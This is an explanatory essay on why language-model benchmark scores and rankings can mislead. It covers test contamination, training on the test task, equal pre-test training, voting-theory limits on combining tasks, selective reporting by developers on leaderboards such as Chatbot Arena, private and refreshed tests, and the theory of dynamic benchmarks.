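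The leading models' scores did not fall, perhaps because their developers removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or because the models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. Remembering the answers would also do little to raise the score of a model that can already solve nearly every grade-school problem. By June 2024 the top scores on GSM8K were above 95%, so the test could no longer reveal much contamination in the best models.

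### Newer tests of level and ranking

Scores have more room to fall on harder questions. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. The recent problems may have been harder, though, and a check of one model can't show whether rankings change.

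In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) ranked open models from five families on three maths tests. The order was much the same on GSM8K and GSM-plus-mini, which has questions in a similar format, but very different on MathQA. Rankings of language models seem to carry over to similar questions, as they did for image models, but not reliably to a different test of the same subject.

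Even when a benchmark ranks models correctly, a higher-ranked model may make no difference to users. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed software developers before and after they upgraded to newer Anthropic models with higher scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks. The rate at which projects accepted the developers' code within seven days did not rise with the benchmark scores. The paper suggests that the older models could already do most of what developers asked of them. As far as the study could tell from the length of task descriptions, the number of files and the share of new features, the developers did not switch to harder tasks after upgrading. The result shows that the benchmark's tasks differ from the work people give the models, but not that the benchmark is stale, because the newer models may well be better at hard problems.

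### Practising for the test without seeing it

Developers often try to keep test questions out of their training data. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for identical passages, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. A check like this can find contamination, but a model can also gain an advantage from training material that contains no test questions.

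Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this *training on the test task*. It covers any use of knowledge about a test's task during training. Some developers add question-and-answer examples to the general text a model learns from. Others try several mixtures of training data and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method:

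1. Represent benchmark examples and a sample of web documents as points in a common space, where similar texts are close together.
2. Score each document by how close it is to the benchmark examples.
3. Train a classifier to predict these scores for all the other documents, and keep those with the highest predictions.

Contamination breaks the rules of testing, because a model that remembers an answer may not be able to solve the next problem. Training on the test task is legitimate and can teach a real skill that also works on new questions of the same kind, so its benefits remain in a replication like GSM1k. But it makes comparisons misleading when one model has practised more than another and someone mistakes the difference in their scores for greater general ability.

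To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices more often. Their main tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects. They fitted the formula

*accuracy = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r*

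Here C is the amount of computation used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, r is the accuracy of a guess, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

Next, they gave all 56 models the same extra training and tested them again. The training for MMLU used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and the training for GSM8K used about 600,000 maths problems. The table also includes two tests they rewrote in MMLU's format.

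| Test | What the model has to do | Lead of newer models (points) | Lead after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose one of four listed answers | 7.3 | 0.5, not significant |
| GSM8K | Work out a number | 19.1 | 0.5, not significant |
| ARC Challenge, rewritten | Choose one of four listed answers | 12.0 | Not significant |
| HellaSwag, rewritten | Choose one of four listed answers | 11.4 | Not significant |

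In their usual format, ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense) don't list the options. The tester checks which possible answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant lead in this format, and their lead on MMLU also disappeared when the researchers scored it this way. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests without knowing more. Memorisation can't easily explain this, because the questions were the same in both formats.

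The researchers also created a lead on purpose by training copies of the older models on the extra questions, which raised the copies' scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. The lead disappeared when they gave the copies and the originals the same further training. This is good evidence that the method can remove an advantage due to practice.

Unequal practice also distorts the ranking of model families. On the original scores, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Meta's Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing on either test. After equal training, models from all three families scored about the same when they had used similar amounts of computation. By the researchers' measure, the improvement since November 2023 in what developers could achieve with a given amount of computation was about a sixth as large after the adjustment.

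These comparisons hold computation constant, so newer models may still have been better overall. Many used more computation, and some performed as well at a smaller size, which makes them cheaper to run. The models compared are now old, so the result may not apply to the best models of 2026.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the thin air. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became normal practice. The researchers likewise propose giving every model the same preparation, because it is hard to detect which models have already been trained for the test.

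Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, trained each of 61 open models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 new models. They then measured how well the rankings on any two benchmarks agreed using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on both benchmarks minus the share ranked in opposite orders.

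| Rankings compared | Average τ, models as released | Average τ after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Natural Questions Open (factual questions) with each of the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Pairs of language-understanding tests | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| The two maths tests | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank 76% of model pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.76 means 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. After equal training, a single number per model accounted for 86% of the variation in scores.

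The rankings agreed more after the extra training, which suggests that it didn't wipe out real differences between models. If it had, chance would have decided more of the order and the rankings should have agreed less. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and rankings agree fairly easily when some models are much larger than others. The high average agreement therefore doesn't show that benchmarks would rank today's closely matched leaders in the same order. The researchers also left out six benchmarks on which the training gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve.

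The adjusted ranking shows how good each model could become after training for a task, which is useful to a company that plans to adapt one. Someone who will use a model without further training needs the unadjusted score, which includes any gains from the developer's own training for the task.

Results can also depend on the practice material. When Wang and Heckel trained one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points. They therefore developed a method that needs only one example with an official answer. The model first practises on that example. It then answers each benchmark question many times and learns, through trial and error, to give its most frequent answer. Because this method uses the test questions, they checked for overfitting by training on half of the questions and testing on the other half. The scores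 on the two halves were almost the same.

With this method, many reported advances in mathematical reasoning nearly disappeared. In published results, variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had trained to reason better scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After all of them had practised in the same way, the original scored nearly as high as the variants. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers, still scored higher, so the method does not remove every difference. On a test of diagnosing patients, practice raised the accuracy of general models to about that of doctors. A low score can come from an unfamiliar format as well as from a lack of ability.

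If leaderboards worked like this, developers would have less reason to prepare for particular tests. *Leaderboard Incentives* models the competition between developers as a game and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer could gain by changing only its own strategy. If every model gets the same training before the test and some mild conditions hold, there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. In practice, testers would need to be able to train every model, which is difficult when a company keeps its model private.

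### How a weak model can swap the leaders

When tasks rank models differently, a benchmark needs a rule for combining the results into one ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat this as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM, rank models by how often they beat other models across all tasks. Here is an invented example with five tasks.

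| Tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 and 5 | B | C | A |

If we compare only models A and B, A wins on three tasks and B on two, so A leads. Now someone adds C, which is worse than B on every task. A beats B three times and C three times, for six wins. B beats A twice and C five times, for seven. B now leads, even though neither A nor B has changed.

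Arrow's impossibility theorem, a famous result about voting, says that no method can avoid all such problems if it uses only the order of the models on each task. Suppose there are at least three tasks and three models, and the tasks may rank the models in any way. No method can then meet all three of these conditions:

- No single task always decides the result.
- A model that is better on every task ranks higher overall.
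- The order of two models does not depend on which other models take part.

Counting wins meets the first two conditions, so it has to break the third.

Averaging the scores avoids this problem, because adding a new model can't change another model's average. But the ranking depends on how far apart the scores are on each task. Suppose model A scores 90% and model B 80% on one task with two possible answers, and A scores 60% and B 68% on another. A leads on average, 75% to 74%. If the organisers replace half of the first task's labels with random ones, the expected scores on that task become 70% and 65%. A is still better at that task, but B now has the higher average, 66.5% to 65%.

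Zhang and Hardt searched for the changes of this kind that would most disturb each benchmark's ranking. Across seven benchmarks that average scores, rankings were much easier to disturb when the tasks ranked models more differently, with a correlation of 0.96. In the worst case, 54% of the pairs among the top 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard changed order, compared with 11% of all pairs on GLUE, whose tasks are more alike. On more than half of the 11 benchmarks that count wins, adding weaker models could move one of the leading models by at least half the number of places in the leading group.

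These are worst cases, and ordinary changes would do less damage. These results still help explain why ImageNet's ranking was so stable. When Zhang and Hardt split its 1,000 classes into 20 separate tasks, the tasks mostly ranked models similarly, and the overall ranking was hard to change. A language benchmark with very different tasks covers more skills, but its overall ranking depends more on the organisers' choices. Equal training should reduce this problem because it makes the tasks' rankings more similar. Differences between the rankings also give an attacker more ways to overfit, as the attack on benchmarks with many criteria showed.

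### Which scores do developers publish?

If two equally good models differ only by chance on 20 benchmarks, each will lead on about ten. By reporting only those, each developer can publish a table of accurate scores in which its own model always wins, so neither table shows which model is better.

This could easily happen in model announcements, because developers choose which benchmarks to include. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* reports that 63.2% of the benchmarks highlighted in 2025 were used by only one developer, and that 38.5% appeared in just one release. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, sometimes within one company. The study covered only announcements, so developers may have published more comparable scores in their longer technical documents. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which included technical documents, counted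 26 different public coding benchmarks in 39 releases by six developers between October 2025 and October 2026.

According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, which no longer separate the best models. Developers may also leave out a test because of its cost or because it doesn't suit their marketing, so a missing score doesn't prove that they are hiding a bad result. The missing scores make it harder to compare these models with the Indian models, which report their strongest results on those two tests.

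Published scores can also come from different versions of a model. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said in an interview that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". He said the team used different models for different benchmarks. A table of such scores may show a combination of abilities that no single model has. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than a model's developer reported.

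The best-documented case of selective submission is on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4. If the variants were all equally good, the luckiest would score about two standard errors too high on average. New votes after the release would gradually correct this error. But if a company chose the variant whose style best suited the site's visitors, new votes would not remove its advantage, which is real on the site but may not exist elsewhere.

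Some companies also received far more data from the site than others. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is training on the test task, and it works even though the site's questions keep changing.

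According to LayerLens (2025), a company that evaluates AI models, the operators defended their rules by saying that all developers are free to submit several variants and that showing some models more often than others keeps the site useful for visitors. A company that tests 27 variants would still benefit more than one that tests two, even if equal freedom to submit answers the charge of favouritism. Some of the paper's researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a developer that had its own models on the leaderboard. The researchers recommend that the site publish the score of every variant, including withdrawn ones, and limit the number that a company can test at once.

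### Private and refreshed tests

Keeping the questions secret makes contamination less likely, but does not rule it out. Testing a model that runs only on a company's servers means sending the company the questions, which it could store. The GSM1k team faced this problem and held back a few extra questions in case the others leaked. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if models became good enough at it, so that others could check their work.

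A secret test also requires trust in the people who run it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private companies for evaluation. A conflict of interest can arise when a developer funds a test of its own models. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a very difficult maths benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. The funding stayed secret until OpenAI announced o3, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the questions.

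Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, works roughly like this. NIST, the US standards agency, does much the same with its face-recognition tests, and often keeps the images secret even after an evaluation ends. Outsiders can then judge whether a test is sensible, but they can't check individual questions for errors.

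Another remedy is to replace the questions regularly with material that appeared after the models finished training. This prevents contamination and limits adaptive reuse, since no set of questions stays in use for long. But the testers have to keep writing new questions and rerunning old models to make scores comparable. Neither secrecy nor new questions remove the advantage of training on the test task, because a model trained on thousands of competition problems is better prepared for next year's competition.

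### Why rebuilding a test around its failures can stall

A dynamic benchmark goes further and collects new examples that the current best model gets wrong. Developers train a model on the enlarged collection, and the process starts again. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked whether this would keep producing better models. They assume that developers can always reach an error rate of about ε on the data they are given, and that a perfect model exists. If the initial data represent the real task well, three rounds help a great deal:

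1. The first model is wrong on at most a share ε of all cases.
2. Half of the data for the second model are cases that the first got wrong. Its error on the whole collection is at most ε, so it gets at most 2ε of the first model's failures wrong.
3. The data for the third model consist in equal parts of the original data, the first model's failures and the second's. It gets at most 3ε of either set of failures wrong.

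A majority vote of the three is wrong only when at least two of them are. The second model is wrong on at most 2ε of all cases, so adding up the three possible pairs gives

*error of the vote ≤ ε·2ε + ε·3ε + 2ε·3ε = 11ε²*

If ε is 2%, the error of the vote is at most 0.44%.

Further rounds may not help. Shirali and colleagues proved that in some cases the error stays at the order of ε², however many rounds follow and whatever weight each part of the data gets, because a model can get worse on earlier data as it learns from new data. If the collection has ten equal parts, a model with an overall error of 2% can still get 20% of one part wrong. They also found in simulations on two popular datasets that progress can stop after a few rounds.

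Wrong labels make things worse, because a model that answers correctly seems to fail wherever the label is wrong. Each round therefore adds more mislabelled examples, and the collection becomes less and less like the real task. A more complicated design, in which organisers run several series of rounds and combine their models before starting another, reduces the error to the order of ε³ but requires much more data collection and coordination.

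The proof concerns how far dynamic data collection can improve models, not how well it ranks them, so a benchmark on which progress has stalled could still rank models correctly. But organisers shouldn't compare models on questions they chose because one of those models fails on them. Another model that makes different mistakes would score higher even if it were no better overall.
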